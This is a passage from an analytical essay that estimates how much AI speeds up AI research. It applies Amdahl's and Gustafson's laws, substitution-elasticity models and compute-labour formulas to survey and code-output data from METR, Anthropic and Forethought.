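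METR's figures may also be too high. About 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI. Its researchers examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. The researchers could see public work from two of the seven, and concluded that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported lower gains than any other group.

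In May 2026 METR criticised an earlier Anthropic survey about Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had used the survey to argue that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR said that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. It also doubted that staff could give calibrated answers, meaning answers that match reality on average. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. In the report on its own survey, METR advises AI companies to ask about value, and to survey managers or productivity researchers rather than individual contributors.

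Time saved on individual tasks is also an unreliable guide to how much faster work gets finished. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) reports 1.5-to-13-fold time savings among METR's own staff, but describes those figures as a soft upper bound on the true uplift.

### What remaining share would explain the gaps?

Suppose Amdahl's law were the only reason that gains shrink. If one stage goes s times faster and the whole job goes S times faster, rearranging the formula gives the remaining share:

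remaining share = (s − S) / (S × (s − 1))

If commits rise 2.8-fold and releases rise 1.3-fold, the share of the original work that AI did not speed up is 1.5 / (1.3 × 1.8), or 64%. AI would have sped up the other third or so, and even instant coding would make the whole process only 1.6 times faster. The table applies the same formula to each gap.

| Comparison | Gain on the task | Gain in output | Remaining share | Speedup cap |
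|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commits and releases, all tools (Demirer and colleagues) | 2.8 | 1.3 | 64% | 1.6 |
| The same, without autonomous agents | 2.4 | 1.3 | 60% | 1.7 |
| Pull requests written, and those with a human comment, per developer (He and colleagues) | 2.09 | 1.13 | 78% | 1.3 |
| Speed and value, lowest value answer (METR's survey) | 3 | 1.4 | 57% | 1.75 |
| Speed and value, highest value answer (METR's survey) | 3 | 2 | 25% | 4 |

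The software figures look plausible. In *Time Warp*, developers spent at most about 30% of their week on coding, broadly defined, leaving a remaining share of at least about 70%. But the result depends on what counts as the task. Lines of code rose 17.3-fold with all the tools combined, and using lines instead of commits raises the remaining share from 64% to 76%.

A deeper problem is that these gains are mostly counts of output, while Amdahl's law uses speeds. Kwa warns that Anthropic's eightfold increase in code doesn't mean eight times as much research. The simplest version of the law assumes that every release needs the same amount of code as before, so a developer who finishes projects 1.3 times as fast would produce 1.3 times as many releases and commits. But even without autonomous agents, developers made nearly twice as many commits per release. A fixed amount of slow human work can't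 explain that by itself, so either the kind of work changed or unfinished work piled up.

Demirer and colleagues use a more flexible model, in which each step combines the previous step's output with human effort, and the two can partly replace each other. They fitted the model to the autocomplete results and got an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code does little to make up for a shortage of human effort. Even unlimited code would increase releases by only about 9%, and the 228% increase in code from autocomplete already achieves nearly all of that. The model assumes that people put the same effort into the later steps as before. Amdahl's law predicts a larger gain because it assumes that they can spend the time they save on the next project.

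With the same values, this model predicts only about a third of the increases in files, commits and pull requests that the economists observed with supervised agents. They attribute the difference to agents helping with the later steps as well as with writing code. If that's right, the shrinkage depends on the tools and should lessen as AI takes on more steps.

### Low-value work and slow adoption

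Gains could also shrink because AI makes it easy to write code that nobody much needs. If so, more reviewers wouldn't help. Apple's app store provides some evidence for this. The share of new apps there with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the additional apps mostly aren't reaching users, though they acknowledge that good apps may struggle to get noticed when so many appear at once. Their conclusion may be slightly too strong, because if the number of new apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number reaching ten ratings would still rise by a third.

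Slow adoption can produce the same pattern without a bottleneck. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) takes laboratory speedups of 21% to 55% and assumes that people use AI for 30% of their coding, which reduces the overall gain to between 6.3% and 16.5%. Putting those figures into the formula gives a remaining share of 60% to 66%, almost the same as the gap between commits and releases. Yet AI can speed up every stage in this example, and the gap would close if people used it for all their coding.

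Low adoption is a weaker explanation for the GitHub results, because Demirer and colleagues studied people who had already adopted the tools. Those people may still have lacked AI tools for testing or publishing, or needed longer than 30 weeks to finish their projects. The effect on releases built up gradually, which fits a delay between writing code and shipping it. In a separate study, He and colleagues also found that gains grew over time, from 1.51-fold three months after adoption to 1.99-fold after nine, but they couldn't tell whether practice or better models caused the growth. Demirer and colleagues attribute the growth in their own data mainly to better models, because early Claude Code adopters' output jumped after a new model was released.

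The review figures are the strongest evidence for a human bottleneck. The volume of work grew faster than the number of reviewers, and work that still got a written comment took longer to get through review. The gap between commits and releases is weaker evidence, since low-value code and delays could explain much of it. A remaining share of around 60% is therefore best read as an upper estimate of how much work a bottleneck was holding back.

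### How closely does software work resemble AI research?

Writing and debugging code is a large part of both jobs. Demirer and colleagues argue that their model also applies to creative work. AI can propose many designs or ideas, but someone still has to choose among them. In research, that means deciding which experiments to run and whether to believe the results. Demirer and colleagues caution that their numbers may not apply to other fields, because software is by far the most advanced use of generative AI.

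Coding gains could well be larger in research. At the company He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44% in code projects started since 2022 but by only about 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Research code is often new, and researchers may throw it away after one experiment. Such code needs less review than a product that customers depend on, so review might slow a research team less than it slowed this company.

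Interpreting an experiment may be harder to hand over than reviewing code. A bug that a reviewer misses may crash the program or lead users to complain, but a wrong conclusion about a training method can go unnoticed while researchers build further experiments on it. Research output is also harder to measure, because an experiment that rules out a bad idea can be worth more than several that seem to succeed. A research team could double the number of experiments it runs, as this company doubled its pull requests, and still not know how much more it had learned.

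## Can researchers get past the limit by changing how they divide their time?

The caps calculated from researchers' hours assume that each project needs the same mix of coding and other work as before. But people who get a faster tool often do more of the work it speeds up. If some of that extra work can replace work that stays slow, research could speed up by more than Amdahl's formula allows.

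### Gustafson's reply to Amdahl

In the late 1980s, John Gustafson and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories used a computer with 1,024 processors to simulate stress in a beam, surface waves and an unstable fluid flow. Only 0.4% to 0.8% of the work was sequential, for which Amdahl's formula gives speedups of about 110 to 200. But Gustafson (1988) reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*.

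The team got these results by giving the larger machine larger problems. Gustafson argued that almost nobody outside academic research runs the same problem on ever more processors. Users choose a finer grid or more time steps until the run takes as long as they are willing to wait. Loading the program and other sequential steps still take about as long as before. He therefore held the running time constant and asked how long a single processor would need for the enlarged problem.

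Gustafson's and Amdahl's formulas are both correct, but Gustafson's uses the sequential share of the run time on the new machine, while Amdahl's uses the share on a single processor. In the earlier example with ten processors, Gustafson's speedup of 9.1 assumes that sequential steps take 10% of the run. A single processor would take 9.1 times as long to do the same job, so the sequential steps would be only 1.1% of its run. With that share, Amdahl's formula also gives 9.1.

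In the illustrative 40-hour week, coding took 18 hours, and making it ten times faster let the researcher finish the same project 1.68 times as fast. If the researcher instead kept coding for 18 hours, produced ten times as much code, and spent the other 22 hours as before, the week would contain 0.55 + 0.45 × 10 = 5.05 weeks of the old work by Gustafson's measure.

This figure equals the weighted average of stage speedups, which overstated the gain when the project stayed the same. It measures progress fairly only if the extra code is worth as much, line for line, as the code the researcher used to write. Gustafson counted computation and left users to decide whether a finer grid was worth having. In research, the main dispute is over how much the extra work is worth.

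### Work that staff would not have done by hand

Staff at AI companies do seem to take on more work when they get faster tools. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them (*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, 2025). Respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, and estimated that they would not have done 27% of that Claude-assisted work without it. The added tasks therefore made up roughly 16% of their work, if it is fair to multiply the two averages.

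Some of the new work resembles Gustafson's finer grids. The team that handles the first stage of training Claude used Claude Code mostly to build new features, and much of that work was running extra experiments. One researcher described having many copies of Claude explore different approaches to a problem at once. Other new work was further from research, such as documentation, interactive dashboards and small repairs that people had been putting off. These repairs made up 8.6% of the Claude Code tasks that Anthropic examined.

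For most kinds of task, staff reported spending slightly less time than they would without Claude and producing considerably more. The time they spent on those tasks should have fallen sharply if they had only done the same projects faster, and not at all if they had behaved like Gustafson's users. Their reports fall between these two cases, but closer to Gustafson's.

Individual results varied widely around the averages, though. Some people spent much more time on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to debug or understand code they hadn't written. Anthropic could not tell how the others used the time they saved. The answers were not anonymous, and people tend to overestimate their own speedup.

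### A model in which work can change its proportions

In July 2026 Kwa published a model that covers both Amdahl's case and less rigid ones. It divides a researcher's work into coding and everything else. Let x be the amount of code the researcher produces compared with the time before AI, and z the amount of other work, so that both start at 1. The value of the research is then

Y = [b × x^((e−1)/e) + (1 − b) × z^((e−1)/e)]^(e/(e−1))

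Here b is the share of time spent on coding before AI, and e is the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. Kwa compares a low elasticity to left and right shoes, where more of one is useless without the other, and a high one to butter and margarine. Economists call this formula a CES (constant elasticity of substitution) function.

Now let AI make coding g times faster and leave everything else unchanged. A researcher who wants to get the most from a fixed number of hours will move time between the two kinds of work until the last hour of each adds the same value. That happens when

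x / z = g^e

The elasticity therefore sets how far the mix of work shifts towards code. Since the total hours are fixed, the new share of time spent coding is

b × g^(e−1) / (b × g^(e−1) + 1 − b)

Putting the resulting amounts of code and other work back into the formula for Y gives the researcher uplift U:

U = [b × g^(e−1) + (1 − b)]^(1/(e−1))

When e = 0, g^e is 1, so code and other work keep their old proportions however fast coding becomes. The uplift is then 1 / (b/g + 1 − b), which is Amdahl's law. In the illustrative week, coding would still fall from 45% of the hours to about 8%, but the researcher would use the freed time to do more projects of the same kind. Moving hours around therefore does not beat Amdahl's limit unless the projects also change to use more code and less of everything else.

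When e = 1, the formula for U would require dividing by zero, but its value as e approaches 1 is easy to find. Close to that point g^(e−1) is about 1 + (e − 1) × ln g, where ln is the natural logarithm. The expression in brackets is then about 1 + b × (e − 1) × ln g, its logarithm is about b × (e − 1) × ln g, and dividing by e − 1 leaves ln U = b × ln g. Therefore

U = g^b

Economists call this case Cobb–Douglas. The researcher keeps coding for the same number of hours and produces g times as much code, as in the Gustafson version of the illustrative week, but each extra piece of code is worth less than the one before. Ten times as much code gives an uplift of 10^0.45, or 2.8, which is between Amdahl's 1.68 and Gustafson's 5.05. If e is above 1, the researcher spends more time coding than before, because the extra code can replace other work well.

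### How much substitution raises the cap

To find the speedup cap, let coding become instant. If e is below 1, the exponent e − 1 is negative, so g^(e−1) shrinks towards zero as g grows. Only 1 − b remains inside the brackets, and the cap is

(1 / (1 − b))^(1/(1−e))

This is Amdahl's cap raised to a power that grows as e approaches 1. If e is 1 or more, g^(e−1) no longer shrinks, and there is no cap. The table shows the uplift when coding originally took half of the researcher's time.

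| Elasticity of substitution | Coding 10x faster | Coding 100x faster | Instant coding (the cap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.8 | 10 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| 1.5 | 4.3 | 30 | None |

The elasticity makes a modest difference when coding is ten times faster and a very large one when it is a hundred times faster. People remain necessary at every elasticity up to 1, since research would stop if nobody did the other work. But at exactly 1, research can speed up without limit as coding gets faster. Keeping people in the loop therefore does not imply a cap unless their work is also hard to replace with more of what AI does. Having no cap doesn't guarantee fast progress, because at an elasticity of 1, making research ten times faster still requires making coding a hundred times faster.

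Substitution helps less when AI speeds up a small part of the job. Owen's participant P4 estimated that AI could speed up 60% of their working time, which gives a cap of 2.5 times under Amdahl's law. An elasticity of substitution of 0.5 raises that cap to 6.25. For software developers who spend 20% of their week coding and debugging, the same elasticity raises the cap only from 1.25 to 1.56.

The large speedups in *AI 2027* also require less automation if tasks can partly substitute for one another. Under Amdahl's law, a 25-fold speedup is possible only if people's share of the work is at most 4%. That limit rises to 20% if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and to 38% if it is 0.7. These limits assume that AI does its part instantly, so in practice people's share would have to be smaller.

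### What eight times as much code implies

Elasticities are hard to observe directly, but a large rise in the amount of code gives a clue. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the number of lines of code each engineer merged per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code itself, and rose faster in 2026, when Claude could work alone for longer. Each contributor merged 2.5 times as much code as in the early years by the fourth quarter of 2025, 5.8 times as much in the next quarter, and 8 times as much in the second quarter of 2026. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the merged code, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

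The eightfold figure compares averages, so the median contributor may not merge eight times as much. Anthropic calls it "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

Kwa first takes the eightfold figure at face value and assumes that coding used to take half of researchers' time. If code and other work must stay in a fixed ratio, as in strict Amdahl's law, useful code can grow only as much as other work does. Even if coding were instant, researchers could only double their other work by spending all their time on it, so useful code could at most double too. An eightfold rise would require coding to have once taken at least 87.5% of their time. So either projects now use much more code relative to other work, or most of the new code isn't useful.

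If the code is useful, its amount also says something about uplift. Code output rises by a factor M, which equals the coding speedup multiplied by the change in time spent coding. In the model this works out as

M = g^e / U^(e−1)

With M = 8 and b = 0.5, each elasticity requires a particular coding speedup and gives a particular uplift, as Kwa's results show:

| Elasticity | Researcher uplift | Coding speedup needed | Share of time now spent coding |
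|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Impossible | | |
| 0.3 | 2.56 | About 114 | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 23.3 | 17% |
| 0.7 | 2.80 | 12.5 | 32% |
| 1 | 2.83 | 8.0 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 2.86 | 5.7 | 70% |
| 2 | 2.91 | 4.8 | 83% |
| 3 | 3.07 | 4.2 | 95% |

Kwa considers it reasonable to believe that coding is less than 23 times faster and still takes more than 17% of contributors' time. If so, the elasticity is at least 0.5, higher than the 0.25 Demirer and colleagues found for software developers using autocomplete. At 0.25, the eightfold rise would require coding to be about 270 times faster. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the models and tools differ. Still, the gap is a reason to doubt either that software results carry over to AI research or that all of Anthropic's extra code is useful.

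Records of how contributors spend their time would narrow the estimate of the elasticity. Suppose coding now took 25% of their week, half its old share. Coding would then have to be 16 times faster to produce eight times as much code, and the elasticity would be about 0.6. If coding still took half the week, the elasticity would be 1.

### Why the estimate barely depends on the elasticity

The uplift in the table stays within 3% of 2.83 for elasticities from 0.5 to 2, although the coding speedup varies almost fivefold. This is because two effects nearly cancel. A higher elasticity makes a given coding speedup more valuable, but it also leads people to spend more time coding, so a smaller speedup is enough to explain the same amount of code.

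The size of each effect comes from expanding the formulas around e = 1. For small changes in the elasticity,

change in ln U ≈ b × (1 − b) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (e − 1)

The first term in the square brackets is the greater value of a given speedup, and the second is the smaller speedup needed. They cancel when ln M is 2, or M is about 7.39. At M = 8 the bracket is only 0.08. Kwa calls this a fun mathematical coincidence. If code output had risen 30-fold, the estimated uplift would range from 3.5 at an elasticity of 0.5 to 8.5 at an elasticity of 2. The elasticity could therefore matter much more if Anthropic's code output keeps growing.

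The uplift depends heavily on the share of time researchers originally spent coding. Kwa uses 50% because it is roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, but he says he is very unsure of it. At an elasticity of 1, the uplift from eight times as much code is 1.9 if coding took 30% of the time and 3.5 if it took 60%. It exceeds 2 only if coding took more than a third of the time. Owen's interviews and the few available time records are not enough to determine which share is closest for researchers at a leading AI company.

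Kwa's figure also leaves out any help AI gives with other work. If AI made that work 1.3 times faster, the uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. To match the fourfold gain in output that Anthropic's staff reported in March 2026, AI would have to make all the other work twice as fast. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower than staff reported.

### Is the extra code worth having?

The estimate of 2.83 assumes that each new line of code is as useful as an old one. Kwa lists several ways this could be wrong, and whether the eightfold figure is informative depends on the size of the correction. With the original coding share at half and an elasticity of 1, useful code has to rise at least fourfold for the uplift to reach 2. If the true increase is half the eightfold figure, the uplift is only just 2.

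AI may write more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, the ten developers who completed tasks both with and without AI added an estimated 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it (95% confidence interval). Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central figure. Dividing the eightfold rise by 1.83 leaves about 4.4 times as much code, which gives an uplift of about 2.1.

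Kwa doubts that wordier code accounts for more than a factor of about two. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times its old level, and the newer models don't seem much wordier than the ones before, so most of the later rise to 8 times should be real. This argument covers only the growth since late 2025, a factor of 3.2. If the first 2.5-fold rise were all padding, the uplift would be 1.8. Kwa also acknowledges that code could become more bloated if researchers no longer have time to read it.

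New code can also be of little value. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to build a diagram of the dependencies between a project's tasks, and to redo all of a project's statistics for a single check. In the model, extra code already loses value as it accumulates, so a further correction is necessary only if people write more low-value code than the model predicts. Kwa also argues that such code must have some value. If AI speeds up writing it by less than 25 times and people still choose to write it, it must be worth at least a twenty-fifth as much, per hour of the work it would take by hand, as the ordinary code they could have written.

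An example from Anthropic shows how hard this work is to value. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Nobody would have spent those four years, so counting them as time saved would overstate the benefit. The fixes presumably helped customers but may have done little to improve the next model.

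The argument that people choose to do the work assumes that they choose sensibly. Kwa suggests that researchers may write too much code because doing it with AI is fun, convenient or encouraged by company policy. The evidence from Anthropic's 2025 study is mixed. Staff said they wouldn't have enjoyed doing 44% of their Claude-assisted work themselves. One person said they were less likely to use Claude on exciting tasks, and another found a day of writing prompts unfulfilling. Enjoyment was not leading these people to code more, though others said AI made them more willing to start things. Anthropic also says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write.

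Kwa assumes that people divide their time well and concludes from the eightfold figure that code can replace a fair amount of other work. Someone confident that code is a poor replacement could conclude from the same figure that people are writing code they don't need.

AI probably also speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. Kwa models these as two kinds of work with an elasticity of 0.5 between them, and assumes that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. For example, a 27-fold speedup on throwaway scripts would mean a threefold speedup on critical code. He keeps an elasticity of 1 between code and everything else. The uplift is then 2.66 if low-stakes code used to take 30% of coding time, and 2.33 if it took 90%. He considers shares outside that range implausible.

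Kwa's calculation contains a slip. Given the weights he assigns to the two kinds of code, a sensible researcher before AI would have divided their time differently from the way he assumes, unless the shares were equal. With weights that match the time shares, the uplift is about 2.4 when low-stakes code took 30% of the time and 2.8 when it took 90%. This range is similar to Kwa's, but the uplift rises with the share of low-stakes code instead of falling as it does in his calculation. Kwa does warn that Claude checked his mathematics but no second person did.

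The average also depends on who counts as a contributor, and Anthropic counts everyone who has written any code in the past twelve months. The average would probably fall if salespeople started making occasional changes, and it would rise if infrequent contributors stopped coding. Kwa thinks a large distortion of this kind is unlikely.

Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, is less sure of that and thinks Kwa draws too much from a single measure. He agrees that an individual researcher's uplift could plausibly be 2. But he argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times than 8. The model then gives an uplift of about 1.6.

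Rush's correction also weakens the evidence against Amdahl's law. If useful code has risen only 2.5-fold, an elasticity of 0.3 requires coding to be about 5 times faster, which is believable, instead of 114 times. Fixed proportions would even be possible if coding once took 60% of researchers' time. The figures that make substitution look substantial and uplift look large therefore both depend on the same code being useful.

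Kwa considered these problems and gives a central estimate of about 2.5. Rush's numbers and the assumptions that keep the estimate above 2 are all guesses, but Anthropic could test them with data it already has. It could measure how many lines AI and people need for the same function, and ask reviewers to rate how much each change in a sample contributed to research, without telling them who wrote it.

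### Can more of one kind of research replace another?

Code is only one input, and researchers might also replace whole lines of research. In a discussion with Newman, who posts as snewman on the forum LessWrong, another commenter imagined two equally good lines of research that each take half of researchers' time. AI makes the first 30 times faster and doesn't help with the second, so Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of 1.9 times. But if both lines lead to the same kind of improvement, researchers could work only on the first. The commenter thought this could make progress more than ten times faster, and Newman accepted that it would have some impact.

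The size of the gain depends on how quickly good ideas run out in the first line, as the commenter acknowledged. In Kwa's model, the speedup in this example is 5.5 at an elasticity of 1 and 10.5 at an elasticity of 1.5. A tenfold gain therefore requires the two lines to be better substitutes for each other than Cobb–Douglas assumes. That may be reasonable for two ways of making training more efficient, but it is much less reasonable for running experiments and understanding their results, because unread results don't improve a model.

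The commenter then compared AI to an unlimited supply of nearly free junior staff who work ten times as fast and never stop. Newman replied that someone must give them tasks and judge what they produce. In 35 years as a software engineer, he could not recall being the sole technical lead of a team that was more than about five times as productive as he was alone. He also worried that experts who stop doing routine work would lose the experience their judgement depends on. In that case, handing routine work to AI could make the work that people keep slower or worse.

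He acknowledged that AI research might be different. The software he had worked on had to be good enough to maintain for years, whereas an experiment only has to show whether an idea is promising. The commenter thought this difference was probably fairly large, and added that a company could train an AI system once on its code and then copy it many times, so it wouldn't have to teach each copy separately.

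In a later discussion of *AI 2027*, Newman gave an example of how a few activities could limit overall progress. Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work, and AI is far better than people at 150 of them, moderately better at 40, and little or no better at the last 10. Those 10 make up at least 1% of the work, so progress can become at most 100 times faster. But this holds only if the 10 activities have no substitute. With an elasticity of 0.5 between them and everything else, a 1% share would allow progress to become up to 10,000 times faster, a limit too high to matter in practice.

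Newman calls the example oversimplified, because excellent choices of experiment could partly make up for slow coding or slow runs. He also says quantity can replace quality when an AI can produce many answers and something can reliably identify the best one. But if AI can't choose good experiments, he doubts that even a large number of AIs choosing quickly would help much.

Both possibilities depend on how easily researchers can recognise a good result. They can replace careful thought with many attempts when a test gives a clear answer, such as whether a program runs faster. But if a person has to interpret each result, more attempts create more of the work that AI hasn't sped up. Anthropic reports signs of this in its own work. As staff produced more code, human review became a new bottleneck, and they now have far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

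## Does waiting for experiments limit the speedup too?

A company that needed no human reviewers would still have to wait for its experiments. Training a model means adjusting its internal settings over many steps, and each step starts from the result of the one before. Faster thinking, by people or by AI, doesn't make the chips finish those steps sooner, so machine time belongs to the remaining share. In the illustrative 40-hour week, the researcher waited 8 hours for runs. If AI did everything else instantly, those 8 hours would cap the speedup at 5 times.

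### When waiting holds a researcher up

Suppose an experiment takes w hours of the researcher's work and r hours of machine time, and the researcher needs its result before planning the next one. The project then produces a result every w + r hours. A researcher with k independent projects can work on the others while one experiment runs. With enough chips for all of them, the average time between results is the larger of w and (w + r)/k. The researcher never has to wait if k is at least 1 + r/w.

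In the table's invented example, each experiment takes 8 hours of work and 8 hours of machine time, and then the work becomes four times faster.

| | Before AI | Work 4x faster | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours between results, one project | 16 | 10 | 1.6 |
| Hours between results, two projects | 8 | 5 | 1.6 |
| Hours between results, five projects | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Hours between results, two projects, chips for one run at a time | 8 | 8 | 1 |

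This researcher needed two projects to stay busy before AI and needs five with it. Each of the five still produces a result only every 10 hours, so a discovery that needs 20 experiments in a row arrives 1.6 times as fast, however many other projects are under way. Five projects also keep an average of four runs going at once, up from one, so they need four times as many chips. If the company has chips for only one run at a time, and they were already always in use, faster work produces no extra experiments.

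The time a single run takes thus limits how soon a chain of experiments can finish, and the number of chips limits how many experiments a company can complete. Buying chips increases the number of experiments much more than it shortens each run, because a company can spread a run over more chips only as far as the work divides. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, an essay for Epoch AI, points out that some computations in a run must wait for earlier ones. He writes that more chips allow more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each one.

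A company could also save time by starting follow-up experiments before it knows which ones it will need. If each result could lead to any of three next experiments, running the first experiment and all three follow-ups together halves the wait but takes four runs instead of two. Doing the same for a chain of ten experiments would take 29,524 runs instead of ten.

### Forethought's interviews with five researchers

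In March 2024, Forethought's five researchers considered how far 30 copies of each employee, all thinking 30 times faster, could get around these limits. In the scenario, computing power for experiments and training kept growing at its recent rate, and the company had additional chips to run the copies. Each researcher picked one of their own projects that had lasted at least a month and estimated how much sooner it would have finished. They then estimated how long several years' worth of AI progress would take.

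Most of them said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said their company already had a backlog of jobs waiting for chips. They also mentioned the need for data from the physical world, especially for robotics, and the difficulty of dividing work among so many researchers, who might spend their time reviewing each other's code.

The table gives Forethought's figures as speedup factors. The last three columns apply only to the experimental part of a project.

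| Researcher | Own project | Overall pace of AI progress | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller runs where possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5–3 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 2–10 | 3.3 | 1.5–2 | Less than no bugs | More than no bugs |
| 3 | 8–11, possibly far more | 20 | 2–5 | 2–4 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.5–10 | 2–5 | 2–5 | "massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | No estimate | 3–10 | 1.05 | 1.1–1.15 | 1.15–1.2 |

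These savings matter because they reduce the machine time itself. Researcher 5's three factors multiply to about 1.4, which would raise the cap from 5 to about 7 if they all applied to the 8 hours of waiting in the illustrative week. Researcher 3's tenfold saving from smaller runs would alone raise the cap to 50.

The researchers disagree about bugs partly because they define them differently. Some included experiments that worked as intended but answered a misguided question, and one thought avoiding those would save a lot. Coding errors waste little time in large runs because teams usually find them at a smaller scale first. Forethought also lists stopping unpromising runs early as a possible saving, but none of the five estimated it separately.

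Coding is most of the work in a small run, so faster coding would let researchers do many more small runs. But some methods work only in large models. One researcher gave the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which helps GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have helped their much smaller predecessor, GPT-2. A company that tested this method only on small models could wrongly reject it.

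Estimates from five people recruited through professional contacts can't establish how large the savings would be. Forethought thinks these five best represent researchers who expect fairly quick AI progress over the next decade, but even they expected 900 times as much thinking to speed up progress by only about 2 to 20 times.

### Converting researcher uplift into overall speedup

Forecasters usually capture the effect of limited chips with the formula that Greenblatt used to convert a fourfold researcher uplift:

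research speedup = U^a × C^(1−a)

Here U is researcher uplift, C is the factor by which experiment compute grows, and a is the labour exponent. The exponents add up to 1 because Greenblatt thinks research would go X times faster if every employee were X times faster and there were X times as much experiment compute.

If compute doesn't change, C is 1 and the speedup is U^a, so a speedup of S needs an uplift of S^(1/a). Greenblatt's best guess for a is 0.55, so doubling the speed of algorithms research takes an uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5. Kwa estimates Anthropic's uplift at 2.5 to 2.8, which is below that.

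Redwood Research's post attributes a third of AI progress to larger training runs. If that third doesn't speed up, the other two thirds must go 2.5 times faster to double AI progress as a whole, because 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2.

| Labour exponent | Research speedup from 10x uplift | Uplift that doubles algorithms research | Uplift that doubles all AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 10 | 21 |
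| 0.5 | 3.2 | 4 | 6.3 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 5.0 | 2.7 | 3.7 |

The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute, so it sets no upper limit on the speedup. Greenblatt trusts it only for increases of less than about 30 times.

Forethought's scenario lies at the edge of that range. If the extra copies add nothing beyond the 30-fold thinking speed, the formula with an exponent of 0.55 makes algorithms research 6.5 times faster and AI progress 4.7 times faster. With the full 900-fold increase, AI progress is 28 times faster. The researchers' range of about 2 to 20 fits the formula better if extra copies add much less than extra speed does.

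The labour side of the formula also shrinks small gains. In *My picture of the present in AI*, Greenblatt estimated in 2026 that AI made engineering at a leading company 1.6 times faster but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour, and labour is only one input.

Compute is also growing, tripling every year according to Kwa, which multiplies research input by 3^0.45, or about 1.6, even if researchers get no faster. If compute grew eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, research would go 5.1 times faster, but only a factor of 2 would come from the uplift. A company that watches for an AI-driven doubling could therefore see research speed up fivefold before reaching its threshold.

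### Where the exponents come from

The usual way to estimate the exponents is to look at spending. If labour and compute combine as in the formula, 1% more labour raises research input by *a*%, and 1% more compute raises it by (1 − *a*)%. A company that gets the most from its budget will then spend a fraction *a* of it on labour and the rest on compute. With any other split, it could get more research input by moving money from one to the other.

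*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies this reasoning to research in general. In US government data, labour makes up around 70% of research and development spending, which suggests an exponent of 0.7. But that figure covers all industries, and leading AI companies spend unusually large amounts on chips. How these companies divide their research spending between people, data and different uses of compute is among the biggest unknowns in the field, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Without that breakdown, outsiders can't calculate the exponent for these companies.

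Other models use an assumed value. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gives research compute an exponent of 1/2, so four times the compute doubles the pace of progress for a given level of AI capability. At the opposite extreme from the 0.7 estimate, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that algorithmic progress depends only on experiment compute, so the labour exponent is 0 and researcher uplift has no effect. The paper defends this assumption as plausible but adopts it mainly to simplify the model, and an appendix considers adding researchers back in.

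AI companies may be assuming quite different labour exponents from outside forecasters. Anthropic wrote that doubling its overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, which Greenblatt takes to mean an uplift of about 40x. If two thirds of progress comes from algorithms, 40x implies an exponent of about 0.25. He believes the same doubling takes about 8x in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, which implies 0.44. He calls for Anthropic to publish its reasoning, but says the 40x may refer to loosely worded survey answers instead of real uplift.

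Later figures from Anthropic offer a rough check. Staff told METR they were about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as before. With the same two-thirds share, those figures would imply an exponent of about 0.34. But if staff overestimated their productivity, as people in earlier studies did, the true exponent is higher.

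### Do labour and compute substitute for each other?

The formula's built-in elasticity of 1 matters more than the exponent when uplift is very large. The next table keeps Greenblatt's weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, holds compute fixed, and varies the elasticity. For an elasticity e below 1, the cap is (1/0.45)^(e/(1−e)).

| Elasticity between labour and compute | Speedup from 10x uplift | Speedup cap |
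|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 3.5 | None |
| 2.58 | 5.1 | None |

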